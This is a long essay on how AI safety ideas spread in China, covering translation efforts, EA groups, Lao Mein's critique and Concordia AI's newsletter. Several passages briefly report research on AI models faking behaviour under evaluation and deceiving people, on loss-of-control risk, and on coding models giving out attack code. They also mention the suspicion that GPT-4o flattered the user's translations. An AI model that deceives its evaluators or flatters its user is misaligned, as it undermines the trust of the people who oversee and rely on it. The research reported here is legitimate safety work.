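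They argued that a general introduction leads to alignment work only if a reader wants to do good, comes to like effective altruism, decides that alignment is important, and then looks for a way to work on it. A Mandarin speaker who got that far would find few, if any, organised ways to learn the skills. None of the earlier steps is essential, because a person can see why AI might be extremely dangerous without any interest in doing as much good as possible.

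The participant also suspected that alignment texts carried less risk than general ones, and Todd's examples suggest why. A course on alignment doesn't need the word 有效利他主义, and its Chinese students aren't asked to donate abroad or join a foreign movement. But Todd's argument about outdated texts applies more strongly to such a course, because AI research changes faster than moral philosophy. A translated course needs someone to maintain it, and the Chinese *Alignment Newsletter*, a volunteer project, had already fallen behind.

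### Open Philanthropy's translation programme

In the same month, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI risk work in the effective altruism movement, offered to pay for translation in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* (2022). The staff member who wrote the call described a translator as a miniature copy of the author. A translator can choose the best one in ten or one in a hundred existing pieces and reach new readers with it without being a brilliant writer.

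The priority list mixed the two kinds of text that people had argued about in the thread on China:

- AGI Safety Fundamentals, a companion course on AI governance, and Robert Miles's videos about AI safety;
- the *Effective Altruism Handbook*, the 80,000 Hours website, and talks by Singer and MacAskill;
- Yudkowsky's Sequences, the blog series *The Most Important Century*, and philosophical essays by Singer and Bostrom.

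Books were not part of the call, because a translator would have to negotiate with publishers.

The staff member acknowledged that someone still has to bring a translation to readers, and that people who don't speak English may struggle to act on what they read because they find it harder to get jobs or attend events in the movement. This second problem is probably worse in China than in France, and it affects the test for uptake more than any translator can.

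By November 2023 Open Philanthropy had made around 40 grants totalling about $950,000, an average of roughly $24,000. It then stopped funding individual part-time translators because its team had too little time to manage them, and invited applications from people who would run larger projects full-time. By April 2025 it put the total at about $1,766,000.

Neither the call nor the 2025 grant page lists Chinese. The call listed 13 languages, including Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Russian and Arabic, and the 2025 page added Norwegian, Serbian and Hindi. Todd had wanted the longest wait before translating into Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic, but by then Open Philanthropy had paid for translation into the last three.

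The call contains a possible explanation. Its author agreed with Todd that politics was a reason for caution about outreach in some languages, and so about translating into them, but did not name those languages. The author disagreed that people should keep waiting to translate into languages such as French, Spanish or Japanese, where the political situation was "less dicey". Chinese seems an obvious candidate for one of the unnamed languages, but that is an inference.

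Open Philanthropy may have funded Chinese work that the lists omit. The call was open to most languages with more than five million speakers, and Open Philanthropy encouraged people with expertise in the politically difficult ones to apply anyway. Hindi was missing from the original list but later received a grant. The 2025 page uses the word "include" before naming recipients, so its list may be incomplete. Open Philanthropy could also have supported Chinese translation through a different programme, or kept a grant private to protect the recipient. In the comments, one person suggested Mandarin, partly because Chinese effective altruists might help reduce the danger of an AI race, but apparently got no reply.

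### Machine translation

Several people tested translation quality in connection with Open Philanthropy's programme. In a pilot project, an intern compared Portuguese translations by professionals with ones by bilingual effective altruists, without knowing which was which, and found the best of each about equally good. The sample was small and only one person judged it. A team translating into Russian reported that Google Translate made fewer mistakes than 80 per cent of its applicants, and that most readers did not notice when a fluent sentence meant something different from the original.

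In 2025 a LessWrong user tried replacing the human translator with Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model made by Anthropic. They had it translate *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre's long essay against building AGI, into 17 languages including Mandarin. The model first wrote a summary of the whole essay and a glossary of important terms. It then translated one chapter at a time, using the summary and glossary each time to keep its terms consistent. The experiment cost about $45, including the cost of having an AI write the software.

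One of Aguirre's main devices did not work in Mandarin. He redefines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, whose initials spell AGI in English. Claude accurately translated the three qualities as 高度自主性, 高度通用性 and 高度智能, but a Chinese reader can't see why they belong together under those letters. The acronym also failed in Dutch and Polish, though it worked in French. A human translator would face the same difficulty but would probably add a note.

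The user could read Dutch and some Spanish, and asked friends about a few of the other translations. A Polish reader found the text quite readable but pointed out that Claude had mistranslated the essay's central image of closing the gates to AGI. A French reader called the style soulless, and a Greek reader thought the translation was accurate but unlike anything a Greek person would write. The user also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to review all the translations. It rated them mostly fine and suggested some improvements, but the user suspected this was flattery. The user reported no verdict from a Chinese reader, so the experiment shows that anyone can produce a Mandarin version cheaply but not whether that version is any good.

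In Polish, Claude translated "alignment" with a word for levelling or making equal, though Polish effective altruists had debated the term at length and settled on a better one. The user suggested that a glossary checked by people could prevent such mistakes in many texts at once. The *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, which Ben Murphy maintains at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a similar resource for translation out of Chinese.

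Wordplay is harder to translate. A Chinese AI practitioner's essay about the meaning of "alignment" is available online in English as *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment (Gemini 2.5 Pro Translated Version)*. The author calls the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, 船司伏魔, which sounds like "Transformer" when read aloud. Google's Gemini correctly identified the design but missed the pun, explaining the phrase as "Ship's Master Subdues Demons" and suggesting that it might be sarcastic. This mistake is harmless, but Chinese users also rely on puns and homophones to discuss things that censors might remove, and a translation that misses those could lose the most important part of a post. Newer models may do better, but a reader who knows no Chinese couldn't tell.

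### Whether delay still makes sense

Todd's advice depended on the assumption that the people who cared most about accuracy could decide when the first Chinese texts appeared. That was plausible in 2018, when a good translation took weeks of skilled work. But by 2025 one person could translate a long essay into 17 languages for about $45, and the scenario *AI 2027* reached Chinese readers through machine translation. If careful people wait now, Chinese readers may get their first impression from a text that an editor rushed out.

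Members of the small groups that Moss described can now translate a LessWrong post themselves and discuss it the same evening, without asking anyone or promoting the result. Much of Todd's caution still applies to the decision that worried him most, whether to put a text in front of a large audience. A WeChat account with millions of followers can spread a bad term in an afternoon and can make only small corrections afterwards, so someone who understands both the argument and its Chinese readers should check the text first. Such people may be as scarce as they were in 2018, but one of them can check many machine translations in the time it once took to translate a single text by hand.

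Even a perfect translation does not let a reader question the author. In an example from 2026, Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Chinese technology company Tencent, argued that value alignment was a "pseudo-concept" because people do not share one set of values and nobody has authorised AI companies to choose for them. Zilan Qian published an AI translation, *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept*, to bring the argument to people outside the Chinese internet. Qian added notes disagreeing with parts of it, but admitted having no expertise in the field. One reader asked for a link to the Chinese original. Another wrote a response on a different English-language site, granting that some of Wang's frustrations were legitimate but objecting that he had no better solution. Wang could not answer that response unless someone told him about it.

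## The small effective-altruism and rationalist groups, and the 2023 dispute over what they had achieved

Todd had hoped that a community of about 100 Chinese speakers would form before anyone wrote for a wider Chinese public. By late 2023 Hong Kong had a group larger than that, though it still relied on English texts. The mainland had a few small groups, and outsiders could not easily find them.

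### Groups in Hong Kong, Taiwan and abroad

Effective Altruism Hong Kong started in 2015 at the University of Hong Kong. *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (2023), by Siddiqui, Lau and other organisers from the region, reported that more than 200 people had joined the group's Slack channel. It had five core organisers, two of them paid part-time. Between 8 and 20 people came to its regular socials, and 107 people had taken its introductory course since 2020. The group posted on social media in two languages, to 350 followers, but was still looking into translating the movement's texts into Chinese.

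The group, which calls itself EAHK, advertised reading groups on MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Julia Galef's *The Scout Mindset*, a book about clear thinking. It listed groups on AI safety and China policy as "coming soon". Members could discuss AI risk in such groups, but conversations at dinners or on Slack leave no public record.

Taiwan had an active group in 2017 that held regular reading groups. These stopped after its leaders and some other organisers left to study or work abroad. In 2023 new people, several of them interested in AI safety, planned to restart the reading groups and translate texts into Chinese. They thought Taiwan could reach Mandarin speakers in a way nowhere else could, because the mainland government was wary of the movement.

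Siddiqui and colleagues list the China Global Priorities Group as "remote" rather than under a city. It organises discussions and supports people who work on China's role in global problems. In 2023 it ran a six-week discussion group on AI and China, and volunteers later turned the readings into a public list, which they updated in June 2025. The volunteers described themselves as non-Chinese and expected most of the list's users to have trouble reading Chinese. The group therefore seems to serve people who study China more than Chinese speakers who want to argue about AI.

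### Groups on the mainland

Someone who wanted to meet effective altruists in China asked on the EA Forum for a list of active groups, after finding a directory for Asia that listed none in China. A reply in *Question about contacting EAs in China* advised going through personal connections, but the name of the best person to ask has been removed for privacy. gpcn likewise directed anyone interested in China outreach to a private form. These precautions protect members but also keep out people without connections.

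A student in Shanghai had the same problem. After following the movement for two years and finding no group in China to join, the student called for co-organisers on the EA Forum in 2023. The student planned to start a national group, recruit members, run introductory courses in Chinese and translate important texts. AI risk was one of the student's reasons.

Many readers downvoted the call, and one commenter guessed that Todd's warning was the cause. Another offered to discuss it privately. Part of the conversation took place in Chinese. One person, who said that MacAskill and others drew mostly on European philosophy, planned to read Mozi instead. Someone replied, citing the writer Lin Yutang, that Chinese people tended to be individualists with the family as the unit, and added that they seldom thought about charity. It is unclear whether the national group ever started.

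Another student had already founded a fellowship at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese-American university, in September 2022. Participants read and discussed effective-altruist texts for eight weeks, although the advertisements avoided the movement's vocabulary. In the final term, nine of twelve participants attended every meeting and one was strongly considering a career in AI safety. The committee that approved student clubs worried about foreign influence, partly because of the group's links to Oxford. The organiser paused the fellowship indefinitely after two semesters. Some participants wanted to continue, but the organiser advised them to reconsider because misrepresenting the ideas could cause trouble in China.

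Others tried to avoid universities. *Engaging international high school students in China into EA* proposes clubs at international schools, on the grounds that the government watches university clubs more closely and that international school students already read English. The founder of the NYU Shanghai fellowship replied that this kind of outreach was particularly risky.

The clearest sign of a Chinese-language group is *EA Community Building Initiative in China*, a funding appeal by an unnamed organisation on Manifund, a site where donors support charitable projects. The organisers say they write for Chinese readers and build in-person groups from those who respond. They present this as the local movement Todd had recommended, though one of their donors called his post "speculative, outdated and honestly mildly insulting". They asked for $70,000 and received $3,934, but said that wealthy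 individuals in China provided most of their money.

In their final report on Manifund, the organisers said they had published a significant amount in Chinese and held more than ten events, typically with 50 people. Outsiders cannot check these figures. The organisers stay anonymous because open ties to foreign platforms can make a Chinese organisation look bad at home. They said their aim was a community of effective donors, and they did not mention AI.

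### Chinese versions of LessWrong texts

As of February 2023, LessWrong's *Translations Into Other Languages* listed no Chinese translation of Yudkowsky's Sequences. Volunteers maintain the list and may have missed some translations.

A Chinese translation of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* may exist. Yudkowsky's 660,000-word fan fiction, in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic, introduced many English speakers to LessWrong. According to Fanlore, an encyclopedia of fan culture, it has been at least partly translated into fifteen languages. When the idea of a Chinese translation came up on LessWrong in 2023, a commenter apparently replied that a well-reviewed one already existed, but gave no link.

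There is no confirmed Chinese equivalent of LessWrong. Siddiqui and colleagues list a small LessWrong group in Vietnam but none for Chinese speakers. However, they left out groups that did not want publicity, so a private Chinese-language group could well exist.

### Lao Mein's argument

In April 2023 a Chinese LessWrong user called Lao Mein published *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*. China had just proposed rules for AI, and some English-speaking readers hoped this meant Beijing would join a treaty to limit the technology. Lao Mein thought they were reading far too much into ordinary domestic regulation. He argued, in part, that almost nobody in China worked on AI safety.

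Lao Mein looked through the effective-altruist, rationalist and AI safety forums in China. He found that most users were expatriates or people living abroad, and that most posts were in English and only repeated or translated Western ideas. The one significant AI safety organisation, Concordia AI, worked on recruiting and supporting newcomers. Only one group, Xiaohu Zhu's CSAGI, did technical alignment research, which Zhu was funding himself. Lao Mein wrote that he saw "no field" after more than five years of attempts by Chinese effective altruists to build one.

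He gave two explanations. Very few people could deal with both Western effective altruists and Chinese engineers. He also thought effective altruism itself put Chinese people off, because they considered it childish to want to change the world. In the comments he added that people held volunteering in contempt and assumed that anyone whose time was worth something would charge for it.

AI risk itself did not put people off in the same way. When he raised it with coworkers, they typically found it interesting, said they would consider changing jobs if a company paid well for such work, and went back to what they were doing. He therefore thought that hiring ten graduates in Shanghai to do technical alignment research would build the field faster than hiring ten expatriates in Beijing to recruit people.

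Lao Mein published a follow-up, *AI Safety in China*, on 22 May 2023. He guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and effective altruists, and that fewer than ten worked on technical alignment. He called effective altruism a "toxic brand" in China. He recommended paying researchers generously to work on something easy to recognise as science, such as interpretability, so that they would tell their friends. He complained that the movement preferred to hire people who promised never to work on making AI more capable, which he said Chinese researchers found repugnant.

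### The replies

One reader objected that the April post gave almost no evidence for its factual claims and asked for links. Another asked whether the forums were public. Lao Mein answered that the Tianxia forums were invitation-only and mostly for expatriates, and that he should "probably dig deeper to find native Chinese discussions". His answer weakens his argument considerably. If he mainly looked at forums that expatriates had set up, he would have found expatriates there regardless of what people were writing on Zhihu.

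A commenter who had left China by 2015 recognised some of what he described but thought the country was far more varied. The commenter knew many young people, online and in person, who cared about equality, freedom and altruism. An interview the commenter had given about AI safety to the magazine *Sanlian Lifeweek* (三联生活周刊) drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. A few readers then got in touch because they were interested in effective altruism or AI safety.

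The view count is good evidence that a general Chinese audience will read about AI safety. The comments are weaker evidence, because WeChat account owners choose which ones to display. Lao Mein had also said that people were receptive to the subject and then forgot about it, so the interview does not contradict him on that point. The handful of readers who made contact are better evidence against his claim that people forget, because they did something after reading.

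The same commenter thought it unfair to say that Chinese effective altruists were merely hoping a field would appear, because five years was a short time and the movement had been much less mainstream even in the United States five years earlier. Another commenter estimated that about ten people had been working on this for a few years, with too little money and too few capable recruits. If so, the lack of a field by 2023 is weak evidence that their methods were wrong, because ten people in a country of 1.4 billion would struggle with almost any method.

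One reader of the follow-up thought the obstacle was almost entirely the language barrier rather than culture, and expected a Chinese audience to be about as receptive as a Western one once someone explained the arguments well. Lao Mein replied that no sensible politician would trust a short argument from the internet over their own experts, and that Chinese experts did not yet take the problem seriously. Soon afterwards, another commenter pointed out that some well-known Chinese figures had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

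Some people entered the Chinese debate independently of the groups. One commenter had written about the danger with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in a Chinese academic newspaper in March 2023, after its editors saw an article they had written in *Time*. This supports the idea that the subject can reach Chinese readers without an effective-altruist organisation, though both writers were again Westerners.

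### What happened to his claims

Lao Mein's claim that no field existed has held up worst. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023) announced a Concordia survey of about 160 pages, including a part on technical research, six months after his first post. By spring 2024 Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI, and named 11 groups that wrote many of them. The count includes work on misuse and on making models forget dangerous knowledge, so it is broader than alignment as Lao Mein probably meant it. Even so, fewer than ten people could hardly have written that many papers.

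His estimates may have been roughly right when he made them. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* that discussion of frontier AI safety "really took off" in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT was the main cause, the later growth doesn't show that five years of recruitment had worked, and it could support Lao Mein's view that researchers would take up the subject once they had a professional reason to. Settling this would require knowing how many of the new authors came through the groups, and nobody seems to have traced that.

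His complaint that Chinese work repeated Western ideas found some support in 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the American podcaster Nathan Labenz describes Chinese safety papers as close to one-to-one counterparts of Western research. He compares *Evaluation Faking* (2025) with Anthropic's work on models that notice when someone is testing them, and DeceptionBench with the British organisation Apollo's research on deception. Another paper starts from the gap between a model's compliant answers and its internal representations. Labenz calls this a "total LessWrong cultural victory".

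But papers on similar topics are not necessarily copies. Researchers everywhere test the same kinds of models for the same failures, and a Chinese experiment can produce a new result on a question that someone abroad asked first. Lao Mein was also describing forum posts that translated Western concepts, and these papers meet a much higher standard. Chinese researchers could have found the ideas in English papers without joining a Chinese rationalist group.

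The claim about who used the forums is still hard to check, since some are closed. The anonymous organisation's Chinese publications and 50-person events suggest that groups of Chinese speakers formed, at least among people interested in giving, but they do not show that anyone built a Chinese-language forum on AI risk.

Calling altruism "toxic" was probably too strong. Eleven of the twelve participants at NYU Shanghai said they would definitely recommend the fellowship, and about four pledged to donate part of their income, some only for a trial period. However, they had chosen to join, and they attended an unusually international university. There is better evidence that the movement's name causes trouble. The fellowship left the name out of its advertisements, and the anonymous organisation hides its links to the movement, although both feared official suspicion at least as much as readers'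 distaste.

### Whether to separate AI risk from the movements

Lao Mein wanted people to present AI risk in China without effective altruism or rationalism. He thought AI safety did not seem strange there, so there was no benefit in attaching it to ideas that did. He called importing the whole package from the West "both unnecessary and detrimental". Another Chinese commenter agreed in part, saying that most people would ignore ideas such as uploading minds but accept a plain argument for the survival of humanity. Lao Mein replied that uploading minds was easier to promote than ending factory farming, because people disliked the altruism, not the technology.

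Others thought he was too pessimistic about altruism. One commenter cited the Confucian ideal of worrying before the rest of the world worries and being happy only after it is happy (先天下之忧而忧,后天下之乐而乐). The media personality Leung Man-tao (梁文道) had said on his podcast that this ideal was a large part of how he saw the world, and the commenter expected Leung's listeners to welcome a series on nuclear war, AI and other catastrophic risks. Such a series would make an ethical argument without needing the movement's name, which fits fairly well with what Lao Mein wanted.

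Rationalism had more defenders than effective altruism. One commenter agreed that nobody needed effective altruism to make the case for AI safety but thought good alignment research required unusually careful reasoning. The commenter argued that plenty of people would take a well-paid job in the field without understanding what makes the problem hard. Lao Mein believed his coworkers already knew what the problem was and only wanted someone to pay them to solve it, but alignment researchers do not agree on what solving it would involve.

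Lao Mein also begged people never to translate *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, because Chinese readers would find it unbearably embarrassing. Several commenters answered that many English readers did too, and that it had still brought useful people to LessWrong. One of them argued that the book would do more good than harm only if the people who enjoyed it were the kind who would be useful in AI safety, and most of those it repelled would have dismissed AI risk anyway. The commenter thought both conditions were roughly true in the West, where many programmers are also fans of such fiction. If Lao Mein was right about China, both might be false there.

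Another option was to keep parts of rationalism and present them differently. One commenter thought the Sequences were wildly unsuitable for China but that forecasting and research on cognitive biases could fit in well. The commenter also worried that rationalism might then spread without any interest in AI safety, which would waste the opportunity.

The boldest suggestion was to restate the arguments in the style of the slogans (提法) that the Communist Party uses to coordinate its officials. "We do not know how to build an AI that knows human values" would become "We do not know how to build an AI with Chinese characteristics". This would cut the link with effective altruism, but a critic feared that officials would picture advanced AI as a powerful rival country and miss the problem of control. The critic also expected researchers to relabel their existing work as alignment to get government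 money, as researchers in the United States had done with nanotechnology. Lao Mein told the commenters not to try it, saying that Chinese people already regarded Party slogans as play-acting.

Chinese scientists had been discussing AI risk without either movement for years, which may have been a disadvantage. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the public comments of three of them and finds their concerns broadly reasonable but sometimes "fuzzy or not fully thought-through". It reports an impression that nobody had tested these views in the kind of tough debate that takes place on LessWrong. That is a reason to want a place for such debate in Chinese, though it would not need LessWrong's fiction, vocabulary or ties to a charity movement.

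It would need unpaid writers, who would be hard to find if Lao Mein were right about volunteering. But he also said that people admired those who worked extra hard to get ahead in their jobs, and a good public argument can help a researcher's career. Zhihu users already write long answers to strangers, most of them presumably unpaid. Lao Mein himself wrote his two posts without pay and answered dozens of objections to them, though in English on LessWrong.

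## Concordia AI from 2022: lectures and translations in Chinese, a newsletter in English

By 2022, Concordia AI was bringing English-speaking alignment researchers and their writing to Chinese audiences, while most of the mainland groups were still avoiding publicity. Since 2023 it has also reported in English on what officials, companies and researchers in China write about AI risk.

### What Concordia is and who pays for it

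Brian Tse, Concordia's founder and chief executive, used to be an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile on the website of the Singapore Conference on AI. He is a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and has co-edited a book on AI governance for Tongji University Press in Shanghai. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by experts from many countries.

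Concordia AI published the first issue of its English newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, in 2023. In it, the organisation calls itself a social enterprise, meaning a business with a social purpose. It gives expert advice, supports AI safety communities in China and promotes international cooperation. It says it is not affiliated with or funded by any government or political group, but it does not say who funds it.

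An organisation in Concordia's position has few obvious sources of money. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an article from autumn 2026, reports that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". A 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of the public security authorities. Many Chinese nonprofits had been getting 80 to 90 per cent of their funding from abroad, but in the years after the law passed they came to get about that share at home. Chinese companies made 77 per cent of all charitable donations in 2023, and most of the money went to established causes such as health and education.

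ChinaTalk describes independent safety organisations in China as generally "thinly staffed or financially opaque". Concordia may have good reasons for keeping quiet about its funding, since naming a foreign donor could cause trouble in China and naming a Chinese one could make foreigners suspicious. But Concordia evaluates and writes about Chinese AI companies, and newsletter readers can't tell whether any of them pays it for advice.

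Concordia AI has at least a loose tie to effective altruism. In autumn 2025 the movement's main website listed a job in Concordia's Beijing office, titled *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*. Job boards often list vacancies without the employer asking, so this does not show that the movement funds Concordia.

### Lectures and translations for Chinese audiences

By August 2022 Concordia had finished what one of its research analysts called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The speakers included Rohin Shah, Max Tegmark, the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger, and Brian Christian, who wrote the popular book *The Alignment Problem*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their output, also spoke. Concordia translated some English alignment texts into Chinese to advertise the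 series. The analyst did not name these texts or say how many people read them or attended the lectures.

This was close to what people in the EA Forum thread on China wanted that summer, and people deciding whether to attend a talk were likely to read the translations. Lectures may also have reduced the danger Todd worried about, that a text would circulate with nobody present to correct a misreading. However, all six of these speakers worked in the West, so the ideas still went only from the West to China.

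Chinese scientists played a larger part in June 2023, when Concordia co-hosted a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment (AI安全与对齐) at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called on Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment research. Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Yao discussed how AI decisions could reflect everyone's interests. Huang Tiejun, who had debated strong AI with Zhou Zhihua five years earlier, talked about how hard it would be to control something more intelligent than people. He argued that people knew too little about building safe AI to end the discussion.

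Concordia also publishes in Chinese through a WeChat account under its own name, 安远AI, and has run courses and reading groups. Its follower and student totals don't seem to be public. WeChat shows readers how many views an article has, but only an account's owner can see how many followers the account has. Like any other account owner, Concordia chooses which comments appear.

Concordia's most visible work in Chinese may now be its own research rather than its translations. In Beijing, it tests AI models for its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform and publishes the results in Chinese and English. The Cognitive Revolution reported in 2026 that the platform covered 47 models and compared their capabilities with their safety in five areas, including biological risk, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia says that *People's Daily* and a newspaper owned by the state news agency Xinhua have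 reported on it.

### The newsletter and reports for English readers

The newsletter has the same title as Lao Mein's second LessWrong post, *AI Safety in China*, but is unrelated to it. Concordia planned to focus on extreme risks from the most advanced models and to publish roughly every two weeks, but it published less often. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered three months, and staff explained that a summit in France and other research had delayed it. They then planned to publish monthly. By the end of October 2026 they had reached issue 31, an average of about one every five weeks, although the last four had come out within two months.

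The first issue of Concordia AI's newsletter covered a United Nations Security Council meeting, a speech by the head of the technology company Baidu, a draft AI law by Chinese legal scholars, and new research on training methods. The highlights of *AI Safety in China #25*, from February 2026, include a review of what the AI developers Z.ai and MiniMax tell investors about safety in the documents they had to publish when they sold shares to the public.

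Concordia has also translated longer texts. In 2023 it set up a website, *Chinese Perspectives on AI*, for English translations of writing by leading Chinese thinkers, and it led a translation of the scholars' draft law for DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

Concordia kept the political content when it relayed Chinese statements in English. In its report on the Security Council meeting, it quoted the Chinese ambassador's call for people to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". It also quoted his complaint about a "certain developed country" that sought "technological hegemony", and explained that he meant the United States. Many Chinese articles about Western essays omit political passages about China. Concordia can include such passages more easily because it is repeating what a Chinese official said in public.

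The *State of AI Safety in China* reports cover longer periods. Tse shared the first, from October 2023, with other guests at the UK's AI Safety Summit. Concordia AI later briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Such readers can act on what they learn, and few Chinese researchers could reach them by posting on Zhihu. An update followed in May 2024. Concordia released the 2026 edition in July, with an interactive website.

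### How a 58-page Chinese report became a newsletter item

On 24 November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, which appeared soon afterwards, covers it in fewer than 600 words.

Concordia staff chose six main items for the issue, drawn from a government white paper, an expert committee, CAICT, a technical paper and two academic essays. All six deal with severe misuse or loss of control. The staff were selective within CAICT's report too. They mention that it divides AI risks into several categories but describe only one, "frontier risks", which consists of models resisting alignment and models developing self-awareness. They also include CAICT's method for ranking risks and its tests of coding models.

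Next they translated the terms, including 安全, which means both safety and security. They describe the report as being "on AI safety" but refer to the "security" assessments of coding models. Both choices read naturally in English, but each is an interpretation. In Ding's *ChinAI #351*, the same report has "Safety/Security" in its title, which is clumsier but keeps the ambiguity.

Concordia begins the item by explaining that CAICT has a central role in setting national AI standards and testing models, and that it published similar reports in 2023 and 2024. Without this background, an English reader could not tell whether the ranking that follows was one professor's opinion or close to official thinking.

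According to Concordia's summary, CAICT ranks risks by their severity, their likelihood and how mature the technology is. Data leaks from chatbots are a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control of an AGI is only a "medium-low" priority because CAICT considers the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it. Concordia notes that CAICT gives no specific examples of high-priority risks.

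CAICT also tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. Concordia reports these results in detail, which helps readers who want to know whether Chinese institutions test for dangerous abilities as well as write about them.

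Concordia gives its own opinion only at the end, under the heading "Implications". Staff conclude that CAICT cares more about cyberattacks than about loss of control. They also call it "surprising" that the report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, because CAICT's president had stressed these in public. This commentary makes the work more useful than a translation alone, since someone who read only the 58 pages might not notice the omission.

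Finally, the newsletter condenses the whole item into two bullet points at the top of the issue. CAICT acknowledges loss of control as a risk but ranks it fairly low, and one of the bullets includes both points. The separate headings let readers distinguish CAICT's claims from Concordia's opinions. But the newsletter omits CAICT's reasons for thinking loss of control unlikely, which readers would need in order to dispute that view.

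Two other English newsletters choose their material differently. Ding's *ChinAI* publishes longer translations and lets readers vote on what he translates, which is how issue 351 came to feature CAICT's latest safety assessments. ChinaTalk also follows what people write online. Its *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, from September 2026, includes a translated WeChat post by a DeepSeek researcher, along with reactions from Zhihu and the social media app Xiaohongshu. By contrast, every main item in Concordia's issue 24 came from an institution or an academic.

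### Who can reply

Readers of *AI Safety in China* can comment under most issues on Substack, the platform that hosts it, but few do. The newsletter's archive page shows unlabelled numbers beside each post, which on Substack normally stand for likes, comments and shares, in that order. Six posts from July to October 2026 have all three numbers. They drew between one and six comments each, 17 in total, and some of these could be the authors' replies. The most liked of the six, an analysis of whether it is safe for China to release its best models openly, had 35 likes and three comments.

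Low numbers partly reflect a small audience. A saved copy of the April 2025 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter advertised "over 1,000 subscribers". Many of them probably read it by email for work and have no reason to argue in public. The only commenter visible under issue 24 praises the update, promises to refer to it in another newsletter in the run-up to an AI summit in Delhi, and doesn't question anything in it.

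There is little sign that Chinese readers take part in the newsletter's comments. Some may comment in English under names that do not identify them, and Concordia's own staff read both languages. But the newsletter is in English and explains things a Chinese specialist already knows, such as which ministry CAICT belongs to. Concordia also invites feedback by email, which may well bring better criticism than the comments, but nobody else can read or build on it.

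Scholars whose work Concordia summarises may not see how the newsletter's readers respond to it. Issue 24, for example, covers an essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He argues that the central government should have the legal power to suspend the development of AI systems that threaten human survival, subject to strict conditions to prevent abuse. An American lawyer who thinks those conditions would fail could comment under the newsletter, but Zhou published his essay in a Chinese academic journal and may never see the comment. Concordia's staff are unusually well placed to pass it on, but the newsletter has no regular feature for this, so someone would have to do it as a favour.

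### Is Chinese safety work further along than outsiders think?

In his *Time* article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse attacks the argument that the United States can neglect safety because China doesn't care about it. Carnegie Council introduced its 2024 interview with Tse and Ng by saying that AI safety in China was "much more advanced" than people generally appreciated, which is a fair description of the case Concordia makes.

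Concordia also helps build the field it reports on. It co-hosted the 2023 forum and then described it in the newsletter. Tse and his colleague Duan Yawen contributed to a paper on AI deception led by Peking University, and issue 24 lists the paper under Concordia's recent work. A lively Chinese safety field makes Concordia look successful and foreign organisations more interested in talking to it. Concordia also has reason to be careful about criticising the government, because it has to keep working in Beijing.

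Yet Concordia regularly publishes evidence that weakens its own case. In issue 24, staff described an expert report for the World Internet Conference that warned of threats to human survival, but pointed out that official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. They also reported CAICT's finding that foreign safety tests emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values. In May 2026 Concordia announced that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its monitoring platform places Chinese models behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, though according to The Cognitive Revolution, most of the gap between China and the United States disappears without those two companies.

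Whether Concordia is right depends partly on what counts as being further along. It has good evidence, including the papers it counted in 2024 and the official documents it summarises, that Chinese institutions publish more on severe risks than many foreigners assume. There is less evidence that these risks are a high priority. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that existential risk is neither central to Chinese AI policy nor part of the country's technology culture. He writes that Chinese companies and policymakers expect AI that rapidly improves itself to be a long way off, and that officials worry more about deepfakes, dependence on chatbots and political unrest. CAICT takes loss of control seriously enough to plan for it but ranks more immediate problems higher, which is consistent with both accounts.

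Other critics object to how the Chinese state defines safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of the official idea of AI safety and security are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Concordia partly avoids counting censorship as safety work by limiting its reports to frontier risks. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a podcast from autumn 2026, comes closer to Concordia's view. Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's technology policy research, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

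ChinaTalk's article on money suggests that a graduate who wants to spend several years on an unfashionable idea about alignment has very few places to do so in China. The largest institutions working on AI safety there belong to the government or have its backing, and most also do other work. A field can produce many papers under these conditions and still leave little room for the speculative arguments that LessWrong began with.

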